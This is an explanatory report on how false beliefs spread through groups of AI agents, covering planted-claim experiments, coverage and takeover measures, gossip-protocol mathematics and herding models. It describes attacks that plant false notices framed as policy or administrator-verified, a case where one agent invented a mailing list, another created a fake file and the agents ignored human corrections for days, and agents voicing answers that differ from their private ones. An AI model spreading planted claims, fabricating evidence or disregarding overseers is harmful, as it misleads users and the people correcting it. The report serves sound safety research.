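# How fast false beliefs spread through groups of AI agents, and what slows them

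## What a belief cascade is and how its speed is measured

A belief cascade is the spread of a belief through a group whose members adopt it from one another rather than from evidence. In this report, the members are AI agents, which are language models that work on a task and exchange messages with other agents. Developers have several agents work together on software, research or factual questions, partly because they expect the agents to notice one another's mistakes. When a false belief cascades, one agent states it, a second builds on it, and after a few exchanges the agents that should have caught the error are relying on it.

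Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, produced such cascades in small software teams made up of AI agents. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a data source migration. In one team, four agents worked in sequence as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer, each reading the earlier agents' output. The product manager included the notice in its output, the architect and engineer usually built on it, and the reviewer then judged work that already relied on it. On average, 89 percent of the agents in that team ended up with the false notice in their work. The team ran on one of six software frameworks that the researchers tested. In the other five, every agent adopted the notice, including the reviewers.

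The notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which models tend to obey. The experiment therefore shows how far an error spreads once one agent holds it, but shows little about how often agents adopt errors.

### Agents, rounds and topologies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a loop: the model plans a step, software carries it out, the model observes the result, and the loop repeats. At any moment, the model's information about the task is limited to its context, which is the text the software gives it, such as instructions, earlier messages, tool results and files. One agent influences another when its output becomes part of the other's context, through a direct message, a shared chat or a file both can open. The context doesn't show whether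 another agent's claim has been checked unless someone adds that information.

Researchers count time in rounds. A round is one step in which each scheduled agent reads its inputs and answers, but the details vary between experiments. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents read what their neighbours wrote in the previous round, so a claim needed a full round to get from one agent to the next. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents spoke one after another in random order. The last speaker had heard the other nine, and a claim could pass through several agents in a single round. Speeds measured in rounds therefore can't be compared directly between the two experiments.

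A group's topology is the pattern of who reads whom. Three simple topologies recur, and a group of five agents is enough to tell them apart. The last column assumes that agents read only messages from earlier rounds.

| Topology | Who reads whom | One-way links among five agents | Fewest rounds for a claim to reach all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 4 | 4, starting from the first agent |
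| Star | Workers read a central hub, and the hub reads them | 8 | 1 from the hub, 2 from a worker |
| Mesh | Everyone reads everyone | 20 | 1 |

These figures are lower bounds, because an agent can read a claim without accepting it. Real systems also fit the labels only loosely. For example, MetaGPT is one of the chain frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, but its later roles read several earlier documents, not only the latest one.

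### Adoption, coverage and takeover time

An agent adopts a claim when it asserts the claim or relies on it, but not when it repeats the claim only to question it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a benchmark for how agents collaborate, provides a workable test, which is whether any substantive part of the reply depends on the false fact being true. Suppose the false fact is that a policy requires a long retention period for data. An agent that proposes keeping the main layers of data for that long and a less important layer for less time has adopted the claim, even though it sounds like it is bargaining. An agent has not adopted the claim if it reports that two teams disagree and asks for a check before planning.

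Not every measurement meets this standard. To fit their mathematical model, Xie and colleagues counted an agent as an adopter when its output contained a random codeword. Codewords are easy to count, but they mean nothing, so the resulting curves describe how agents copy text, which is at best a stand-in for how they come to rely on a claim. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" to mean a commitment that an agent stores and acts on. It does not claim that models believe things as people do, and a cascade can cause harm even if they don't.

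Coverage, written S(t), is the share of agents that have adopted the claim by round t; an agent that has since dropped the claim no longer counts. For a group of n agents,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

where s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. Researchers estimate it by running the same experiment many times.

The measured share of agents that accept a false claim depends on which agents are counted and how the results are averaged. Yu and colleagues leave out the agent that plants the claim, because it accepts by design. Xie and colleagues include it, so their teams of five start at 20 percent before any other agent has accepted the claim. In Yu and colleagues' fully connected groups running the model Qwen3-8B, an average of 84.4 percent of honest agents accepted the false claim by the last round. But for 81.7 percent of the claims, every honest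 agent accepted, so the remaining groups must have averaged only about 15 percent. A smooth average curve can completely hide the fact that usually either all the honest agents in a group accepted the claim or almost none did.

Takeover time is the number of rounds until coverage first passes a stated level, which is 80 percent unless a study uses another. In a team of three or four agents, passing 80 percent requires all of them. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of twelve in which some agents always voted to dismiss a security alert. They counted a group as captured once at least 75 percent of the honest agents chose dismissal for three rounds in a row, and used the first of those rounds as the capture time. The three-round requirement makes this rule stricter, since a brief swing doesn't count as a takeover.

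Some runs ended before capture. Statisticians call these runs censored, because we know only that capture would have come after the last round, if at all. Leaving them out of the average time to capture would make the spread look faster than it is.

### Speed against final reach

How fast a claim spreads and how many agents it finally reaches are separate quantities. The coverage figures below are invented. They describe a group of ten agents with no remedy and with each of two remedies.

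| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remedy A | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Remedy B | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Remedy A delays takeover from four rounds to eight but doesn't prevent it. Remedy B prevents takeover, although it has no effect in the first two rounds. At round 4, coverage is 30 percent under A and 50 percent under B, so an experimenter who stopped there would recommend A. By round 8, coverage is higher under A than under B.

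Both patterns appear in experiments. When Magistrali and Shani let honest agents see one another's reasons, four runs with six attackers among the twelve agents showed no capture within twenty rounds, but captures did occur in runs of sixty rounds. Stopping at twenty rounds would have made a delay look like prevention. Among the six models that Huang and colleagues compared, GPT-OSS-120B had the fewest agents on the false answer after one round and the most at the end. Yu and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they sent a correction to every honest agent from round 6 onward. It cut final acceptance from 84.4 to 27.8 percent but could not affect the first five rounds.

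The distinction between reach and speed also matters for claims about topology. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, simulated populations of 10,000 agents with update rules taken from eight language models, and found that topology explained almost none of the variation in a population's final state, which is a measure of reach. Yu and colleagues likewise saw similar final acceptance across topologies for most models, but the timing differed. In the Qwen family, the last switch to acceptance came at round 3.7 on average in groups split into two communities and at round 5.1 in fully connected ones. This does not show that beliefs spread more slowly through fully connected groups, because the measure leaves out agents that accepted in round 1 and never wavered, and so captures only the agents that took longer to settle.

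### Honest errors and planted falsehoods

A false claim can start as an agent's own mistake, without anyone trying to deceive the group. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes a case from 2025, in a public experiment where agents from several companies share a group chat and files. While four agents were organising a party, the model o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. It told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

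A planted falsehood differs from an ordinary slip in that someone has chosen its wording and entry point, and often has an agent repeat it every round. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into a message as a bare statement, it rarely reached the team's final product in most settings. When they presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached the final product in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. Most of the available experiments plant their claims, so they probably overstate how fast an ordinary slip would spread.

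After the first step, the two kinds are hard to tell apart. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver had left. To the agent receiving it, such a message is a sincere report from another agent.

### What an agent says and what it answers alone

A coverage curve can look very different depending on whether it counts what agents say in the chat or what they answer in private. After every round, Huang and colleagues asked each honest agent the factual question in a separate call that no other agent saw. With three attackers in a group of ten, the honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of the turns that followed exposure to the claim. They endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent of those turns, and in most of the rest they ignored the claim in the chat or hedged. Someone monitoring only the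 transcript would therefore have missed more than half of the spread.

An agent can also privately disagree with the visible majority but state the majority's answer anyway. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, call this withholding. If the agent's private answer has changed too, they call it internalizing. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses models' internal activations to study the same question, and describes agents that gave in to the majority while still representing their original premise.

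Studies differ in what they mean by asking an agent alone. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents could see the last five rounds of discussion when they answered the private question. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents answered a private question before any discussion, in a separate context without group history. The second kind of question measures the model's view before it joins the group, but barely predicts what it will accept there. Yu and colleagues' models accepted at most 9.1 percent of the false claims when they saw only the claim, and between 33.7 and 96.0 percent after ten rounds in a group.

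Whether to count agents' public statements or their private answers depends on what the group does next. Public statements decide the outcome if the group votes on them, but private answers are the better guide if each agent acts separately.

### Why speed matters

The faster a false belief spreads, the less time a checker or a person has to step in. In Huang and colleagues' groups, about 80 percent of the eventual spread had happened by round 4, so a review at the end of the 16 rounds would have come much too late to prevent most of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Hops and rounds are different units, but this suggests that waiting for a visible symptom is hardly better than waiting for a final review.

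A person has even less time to intervene. In one set of Xie and colleagues' runs without any defence, a team finished its whole task in 41 seconds on average. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through a system faster than a human can intervene, and at that pace it plainly can. But having time to intervene does not guarantee success. The people watching the AI Village spent four days objecting, and for most of that time their objections had no effect.

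Researchers disagree about what determines a cascade's speed. In gossip models, which come from the study of how computers pass data around a network, one contact with an adopter is enough to spread a claim. In economic herding models, each agent infers what others know from their choices and eventually copies them against its own evidence. In threshold models, an agent adopts a claim only after several peers endorse it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports S-shaped responses to peers, which are consistent with threshold models.

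The proposed remedies are to add more agents, check claims against evidence from outside the group, and assign an agent to disagree. Any of them might also slow a true correction, which spreads through the same messages.

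## Gossip protocols and the view that one contact is enough

Gossip protocols spread data through a computer network without a central distributor. Each computer repeatedly contacts another at random, and if one has newer data, the other copies it after that single contact. By analogy, a false claim can pass between AI agents whenever one reads another, so its speed depends on who reads whom and how often the reader adopts the claim.

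Xie and colleagues found that one official-sounding message was usually enough to get a false claim into a team's final product, which supports the view that one contact is enough. The view can also be tested by experiment, because the mathematics of gossip is well developed and predicts how many rounds a claim takes to spread.

### What gossip protocols were built for

*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989, first published in 1987) explains why Xerox engineers needed a gossip protocol for the Clearinghouse, a directory that translated names into machine addresses. Several hundred servers held copies of parts of the directory, and a change at one server had to reach all the others with a copy. The servers mailed out each change. As a backup, each server compared its data with another server's at night, and when two disagreed, the correct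 entry was mailed to every site. For a part of the directory stored at 300 sites, this could produce 90,000 messages a night. Mail, file transfer and name lookup broke down under the load.

Their alternative was to treat a new entry as a rumour. A server that has just received the entry contacts other servers at random and passes it on. It stops once it has contacted too many servers that already have the entry. The rumour may therefore die out before it reaches every server. If a server stops with probability 1/k each time it contacts one that already has the entry, the equations predict that about 20 percent of servers miss the entry when k is 1 and about 6 percent when k is 2. A claim among AI agents could stop spreading in the same way if the agents that hold it stop mentioning it.

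A Clearinghouse server compared the timestamps of two entries and kept the later entry, without checking whether the address was right. That makes sense for a directory, where the newest address is normally correct, but a wrong entry with a recent timestamp would replace a right one at every site as efficiently as a correct update would replace an outdated one.

Some researchers want AI agents to use gossip deliberately. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes it as a layer beneath existing agent protocols, so that agents in large groups can find one another, share workloads and detect failures. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) makes a similar case and lists trust among the open questions. Such a layer seems unlikely to be safe until the question of trust is answered, because the protocol spreads false messages as fast as true ones.

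### Push, pull and push-pull

Suppose one of n agents knows something new, any agent can contact any other, and an agent that hears the news always accepts it.

In push, every informed agent picks another agent at random in each round and tells it. At first, almost every call reaches an agent that does not know yet, so the number of informed agents roughly doubles each round. Growing from one agent to n by doubling takes log₂ n rounds. Towards the end, most calls are wasted on agents that already know. With about n agents calling, any particular uninformed agent escapes all the calls with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37 percent. The uninformed group therefore shrinks to about 37 percent of its size each round, and it takes about ln n rounds to clear. Together, the two phases give

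$$T_{\text{push}} \approx \log_2 n + \ln n$$

Frieze and Grimmett proved this result in 1985, and Pittel narrowed the margin of error in 1987.

In pull, every uninformed agent picks another agent at random and asks it for news. The start is unreliable because, in a large group with one informed agent, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody asks that agent in the first round. Once most agents are informed, the rest learn the news very quickly, because an agent stays uninformed only if it asks another uninformed agent. If 10 percent of the agents are uninformed, about 1 percent will be after the next round and about 0.01 percent after the round after that.

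In push-pull, every agent contacts a random partner each round, and if either of them knows the news, it tells the other. In 2000, Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues showed in *Randomized Rumor Spreading* that this combines the dependable start of push with the fast finish of pull. Early on, an informed agent makes one call and receives about one each round, so the number of informed agents roughly triples.

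| Method | Rounds until all are informed, up to a constant | 8 agents | 256 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log₂ n + ln n | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| Pull | log₂ n + log₂ ln n | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Push-pull | log₃ n + log₂ ln n | 2.9 | 7.5 |

The group grows 32-fold between the last two columns, but the time less than triples. This slow increase in time makes gossip attractive to engineers, but it also means there might be little more time to react to a false claim in a large network of agents than in a small team.

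The formulas are asymptotic, meaning they describe large groups. *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (Panagiotou and Reisser, 2021) gives a constant of about 1.18 rounds that is missing from the push formula. Adding it can make the estimate less accurate for a typical agent team. With three agents that never call themselves, the first call always informs a second agent. Each of those two then has an even chance of calling the third, so the last step takes 4/3 rounds on average. The true expected time is 2.3 rounds, but the formula with the constant gives 3.9. Calculating the expected time directly is better for small groups.

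Karp and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of messages. Push-pull needs far fewer than push, and they argued that there were limits on how far the number could be reduced. *Optimal epidemic dissemination* (Mercier, Hayez and Matos, 2017) contradicted two of those limits with methods that use barely more than one message per computer. The time still grows with the logarithm of n, so the dispute does not affect the speeds in the table.

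A more important change, if the receivers are language models, is to let calls fail. Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, analysed calls that succeed only with probability p. This is the closest counterpart in the gossip literature to an agent that reads a claim and may or may not accept it. Push then takes about

$$\log_{1+p} n + \frac{1}{p}\ln n$$

rounds. At p = 0.5, the figure for 256 agents rises from 13.5 to 24.8. Push-pull goes from 7.5 to 12.6, because its fast finish disappears: an uninformed agent can ask an informed one and still come away with nothing. It keeps a lead over push, but only by a constant factor.

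### Sparse networks and bottlenecks

When agents can contact only their neighbours, a bottleneck can hold a claim back. Conductance measures how bad the worst bottleneck is. Take a set of agents S and add up the number of links that each of them has. This sum is the volume of S. Then count the links that lead out of the set and divide by the volume. The conductance φ is the smallest ratio among all sets that have at most half of the network's total volume:

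$$\varphi = \min_{S} \frac{\text{links leaving } S}{\text{volume of } S}$$

In a six-agent mesh, the worst set is any three agents. They have 15 link ends between them, and nine links lead out, so φ is 0.6. If the six agents are instead split into two groups of three, with every pair linked within each group and one link between the groups, each group has seven link ends and one link leading out, so φ falls to 1/7, or about 0.14.

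Giakkoupis (2011), in *Tight bounds for rumor spreading in graphs of a given conductance*, proved that push-pull almost certainly informs everyone within a constant times (log n)/φ rounds. He also showed that some networks need that long, so no better bound can hold for every network with a given conductance φ. By this measure, the two-cluster group could take about four times as long as the mesh. The theorem describes how the time scales as networks become larger or more divided, but it is little help in predicting the number of rounds for a small team. One step of the proof contains a factor of more than 96, which would allow hundreds of rounds for six agents.

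The direction of contact also matters. On a star of n agents, push takes at least n − 1 rounds because the hub can call only one worker per round. With pull, a claim that starts at the hub reaches every worker in one round. AI agents are closer to pull, because a worker's software normally gives it the hub's latest message without waiting for the hub to choose that worker.

### In a shared chat, everyone is exposed at once

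Many AI agents share a single conversation. In the group chat of AutoGen, one of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, every message joins a history that all participants read. Exposure therefore takes one round whether the group has three agents or thirty, while in gossip theory the number of rounds usually grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

Agents that read the claim may not accept it. The transmission probability, β, is the chance that reading one adopter's post makes an agent adopt the claim in that round. If one agent posts a false claim, on average a share β of the other agents adopt it in the first round, regardless of group size. Adopters may later drop the claim, and the recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an adopter does so in a given round.

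*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) explains why a chat and a gossip network behave differently. If each sender has a fixed amount of exposure to give, adding links only divides it among more readers. Push works this way because an informed agent makes one call per round however many neighbours it has, so the number of informed agents can at most double each round. In a chat, each additional reader gets the whole message. Anyone modelling AI agents therefore has to state which of the two cases they assume before predicting how a larger group will behave.

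### The transmission model of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues built a model on the second assumption. In their matrix A, the entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. As in the definition of coverage, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t.

Start with a single agent i that does not hold the claim. It reads agent j, which holds the claim with probability $s_j(t)$ and, if so, passes it on with probability β. The chance that j fails to persuade i is therefore $1 - \beta a_{ij} s_j(t)$. If all such attempts are independent, the chance that everyone fails is the product of these terms, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

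$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - \beta a_{ij} s_j(t)\bigr)$$

This is the product-form adoption rule. An agent holds the claim in the next round if it held it already and did not drop it, or if it did not hold it and has now adopted it:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)f_i(t)$$

Early in a cascade, all the probabilities are small. Products of small numbers are negligible, so $f_i$ is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, and the factor $1 - s_i(t)$ is close to 1. This leaves a linear equation for all the agents together:

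$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. When the same matrix applies every round, the long-run growth rate usually depends on its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), is roughly the number of agents that each adopter exposes per round once the pattern has settled. In a mesh of n agents, it is n − 1. In a star with four workers, it is 2, because the hub exposes four workers, those workers all expose the one hub, and a fourfold increase over two rounds is equivalent to doubling each round.

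The number of adopters thus grows by a factor of about $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$ each round. It increases if this factor is above 1, which means

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

A claim spreads through the group if agents pick it up faster than they drop it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) derives an equivalent condition from a single matrix, which describes how much each agent's false claims contribute to those of every other agent in the next round. False claims die away if the matrix has a spectral radius below 1.

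### What the fitted parameters show

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per topology, and counted how many agents reproduced the random codeword. Of the last two columns below, one comes from multiplying out the condition and the other gives the final coverage they reported.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
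| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

The recovery rates are very low. In the mesh, an agent that had picked up the codeword had a 2.5 percent chance of dropping it in each round. The growth condition would hold there for any β above 0.6 percent, so it barely helps to distinguish dangerous claims from harmless ones. β matters much more because it determines how quickly a claim spreads.

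The model's curves follow the data closely in these three topologies, with a typical error of 3 to 4 percentage points. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers fitted two parameters to four points on each curve. The model also starts with every agent equally likely to hold the codeword, which ignores where the codeword entered the group. Codewords suit this model unusually well, because they contain nothing to doubt and a second source could not make them more believable.

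Xie and colleagues then fitted the model to logs of actual attacks, in which the agents passed on false claims. The typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. β was 0.36 and 0.27 in the two mesh frameworks, close to the codeword result, and 0.99 and 0.59 in the two chain frameworks. It was 0.47 and 0.22 in the two star frameworks, so even groups with the same topology can differ by a factor of two.

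Xie and colleagues treat β as the agents' susceptibility and A as their exposure. But β falls from 0.92 to 0.37 when similar agents move from a chain to a mesh, so the two are not cleanly separated. A plausible explanation is that agents give less weight to a claim from one of four sources than to a claim from their only source. Whatever the reason, a β estimated in a pipeline can't be relied on to predict what will happen in a group chat.

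### A worked example with six agents

Consider six agents in a mesh. One of them is a permanent adopter that asserts the false claim in every round and never drops it. The other five start without the claim, and δ is 0. Let x be the probability that any one of these five holds the claim. Each reads the permanent adopter and four others like itself, so the product-form rule gives

$$x(t+1) = 1 - \bigl(1-x(t)\bigr)(1-\beta)\bigl(1-\beta x(t)\bigr)^4$$

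At β = 0.37, the mesh value from the codeword experiment, x is 0.37 after the first round. Coverage, which includes the permanent adopter, is then (1 + 5 × 0.37)/6, or 0.475. In the second round, the new adopters also repeat the claim, and coverage rises to 0.82.

| Expected coverage after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.37 | 47.5% | 82% | 97% | almost 100% |
| β = 0.185 | 32% | 52% | 72% | 86% |
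| β = 0.37, but new adopters never repeat the claim | 47.5% | 67% | 79% | 87% |

In this model, halving β delays takeover from round 2 to round 4. Stopping new adopters from repeating the claim causes the same delay, even if they still believe it. A remedy can therefore work equally well by making agents either more sceptical or quieter.

Group size has a smaller effect, and larger groups reach high coverage sooner, whereas in gossip protocols they take longer. With β still at 0.37, a group of three passes 80 percent expected coverage in round 3, while a group of thirty passes it in round 2, reaching 99 percent. The larger group is faster because more agents read the belief and then repeat it. If β falls as agents read more sources, as the fitted values suggest, this speed-up would shrink or vanish.

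The example also shows that in a small team, the early phase described by the growth condition ends after one round. The condition predicts that the number of adopters grows by a factor of 1 + 0.37 × 5, or 2.85, per round. This is exactly right for the first round, which ends with an average of 2.85 adopters, but for the second round it predicts more than eight adopters in a group of six.

The result here also depends on which agents count towards coverage. If only the five honest agents count, coverage is 78 percent after round 2, so takeover comes in round 3. Halving β then delays takeover by one round instead of two.

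Permanent adopters also limit what the condition can predict. It covers whether a claim that enters once will grow, but an attacker that never gives up the claim reintroduces it every round. With β at 0.05 and δ at 0.5, the condition fails by a wide margin in the six-agent mesh, yet the claim persists in the model, which settles with about 13 percent of the honest agents holding it at any time.

### Where the condition fails: a one-way chain

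Suppose that β is 1 and δ is 0 in a one-way chain of n agents. The claim moves one step per round and reaches all of them after n − 1 rounds. But ρ(A) is 0, so βρ(A) is also 0, and the condition predicts no amplification.

The reason is that the spectral radius measures what happens when influence circulates, and in a pipeline it only moves forward. Each multiplication by A moves the claim one place along the chain, and after n multiplications the claim has left it. The pipeline therefore finishes before the long-run behavior that eigenvalues describe can appear.

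The codeword experiment is an example of this failure. With δ fitted at 0.005 and βρ(A) at 0, the condition implies that the codeword would eventually die out in the chain, although it reached 92 percent coverage. Both can be true because the experiment lasted only five rounds, and at that recovery rate the first agent would need about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the codeword.

Adding a single backward link to the chain raises ρ(A) from 0 to 1, so the condition then predicts strong growth instead of decay. Xie and colleagues tested a chain in which each neighbouring pair had a 30 percent chance of such a link. With β at 0.85 and δ at 0.02, its final coverage was 82 percent, lower than that of the chain without backward links. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, but it seems unreliable for pipelines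 even as a heuristic.

Their rule for finding the most dangerous entry point has the same weakness. It picks the agent with the largest weight in the principal eigenvector, the pattern that comes to dominate when the matrix is applied repeatedly. In a star, this correctly identifies the hub. In a one-way chain, all the weight falls on the last agent, so the rule picks that agent even though nobody reads its output and the most dangerous entry point is the first agent.

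The product-form rule still works for the chain. If agents get a fresh chance to adopt the claim in every round and never drop it, each step takes 1/β rounds on average. At β = 0.92, the four steps in a chain of five agents would take about 4.3 rounds. If each agent acts only once, as in many software pipelines, the claim instead has a 0.92⁴, or 72 percent, chance of reaching the last agent. Simulating the rule round by round is easy for a team of this size, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

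### The assumption of independent exposures

The weak point of the one-contact view is that it multiplies the chances of failure, which assumes that each exposure acts independently. At β = 0.37, one adopter persuades an agent with probability 0.37, two with 0.60, three with 0.75 and five with 0.90. The first contact always adds the most. In this view, agents that have not adopted the claim have no influence, and an agent that has rejected the claim nine times is as likely to accept it on the tenth reading as it was on the first.

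Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this response directly. They showed the model Mistral 7B one of four short political posts, told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would share it too. They repeated each question 200 times. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the model shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. If each exposure acted independently, each sharer would contribute a probability of about 0.005 or less, and 20 sharers would raise the total to no more than 0.10. With 20 sharers out of 100 accounts, the measured probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

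The results for one post, on the right to own a gun, contradict the product-form rule even more clearly. The model shared it with probability 0.82 when one of three accounts had done so, but with probability 0.01 or less when two of ten had. No value of β can produce that drop, because under the rule an additional adopter can never make sharing less likely. The accounts that had not shared the post must have made the model less likely to share it.

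The result with three accounts still fits the one-contact view, because a single sharer was usually enough for the model to share that post. For the other three posts, the probability of sharing after one sharer was 0.23 or lower. An agent can also share a post without believing it, and the prompt told the model to maximise engagement. Agents in an ordinary group chat read messages but don't see a tally of who has stayed silent, so silence may influence them less.

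*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* measured adoption itself and found S-shaped responses. These do not fit the product-form rule either, because under that rule the first peer raises the chance of adoption the most. But when the instructions made the agent credulous, one peer was enough to make it adopt even an implausible claim.

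## Economic herding and the view that agents infer from others' choices

In economic herding models, agents copy others because those choices reveal something about the others' evidence. Choosing not to adopt a claim also reveals something, which may be why the model tested by Baumann and Starnini became less likely to share a post when most accounts had not shared it.

On this view, a herd often forms after two or three choices, whether the group has five members or five thousand. The members can all be perfectly rational and still make the same wrong choice.

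### Why copying can be rational

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that the others can't see and that may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first.

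That person goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a signal for A. That signal cancels out her own signal for B, so she falls back on the 51 percent and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

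If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls this loss to later people the herd externality. The second person doesn't share the loss, so she has no reason to avoid causing it.

In Banerjee's formal model, there are many options, only one is right, and some people have no signal. Suppose half the people get a signal and 70 percent of signals are right. His formula gives a probability of about 18 percent that nobody ever picks the right option, however large the group. If the same people chose without looking at one another, somebody in a large group would almost certainly pick the right option.

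### How two choices can start a cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often this happens in a simpler case. There are two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Agents choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. The signals are independent, and each is right with probability p. An agent that finds both answers equally likely flips a coin. An information cascade begins when an agent's choice no longer depends on its own signal.

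Let p be 0.7 and let A be the right answer. The first agent follows its signal. The second agent makes the same choice if its own signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the agent flips a coin.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) | 0.595 |
| Both B | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) | 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.3/2 + 0.3 × 0.7/2 | 0.21 |

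Suppose that the first two agents chose B and the third has a signal for A. Two choices of B are 0.595/0.195, or 3.05, times as likely if B is right as if A is right. The third agent's own signal is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if A is right. The odds in favour of B are therefore 3.05/2.33, or about 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 57 percent, so the third agent copies the first two. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen B whatever its signal, so it learns nothing from that choice and copies too.

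If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third agent. Each pair of choices starts a cascade with probability 0.79, so a cascade begins after 2/0.79, or about 2.5, choices on average. After four choices, 96 percent of groups are in one. The share of cascades that are wrong is 0.195/0.79, or about 25 percent. For any p, it is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

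The last column below shows how often ten agents would be wrong if they could see all ten signals and went with the majority.

| Signals that are right | Average choices before a cascade | Cascades that are wrong | Wrong answers with ten pooled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 | 37% | 27% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 14% | 2% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 6% | 0.1% |

More accurate signals make cascades start slightly sooner and go wrong much less often. But copying still leaves most of the group's information unused. When each signal is right 70 percent of the time, an agent in a herd is right 75 percent of the time, only five points more than if it had relied on its own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that a group that sees only choices never gets more than half of the improvement it would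 eventually get from seeing all the signals.

A cascade can start well before takeover. If ten agents choose one at a time, the first two pick the wrong answer, and the rest copy them, coverage passes 80 percent only with the ninth choice. If the other eight instead answer together after reading the first two, all eight copy them and takeover comes in the next round. The schedule can therefore matter more than group size. Banerjee found that a large population can do better if its first members choose without seeing one another, since their choices then reveal what they know.

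### Who chooses first, and what checking costs

The order of the signals can decide the outcome. If the first two agents have signals for A and the next two have signals for B, the group may settle on A before the second pair has any influence. With the order reversed, the same four signals can lead everyone to B.

A small difference in reliability matters even more. Suppose that the first agent's signal is right slightly more than 70 percent of the time and everyone knows it. The second agent then copies the first instead of flipping a coin, because the first agent's evidence is always better than its own, and everyone after it copies too. The herd relies on a single signal and is right about 70 percent of the time, down from 75. A public notice at the start would have the same effect if it were slightly more reliable than an agent's own signal. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues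 note that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the most respected judges from settling a case by speaking first.

This may explain why the false claims that Xie and colleagues presented as company policy spread so well. An agent that thinks a source is better informed than itself needs only one message from it to adopt a claim. A single exposure can also be enough in gossip models, but in the herding view this depends on how reliable the source seems.

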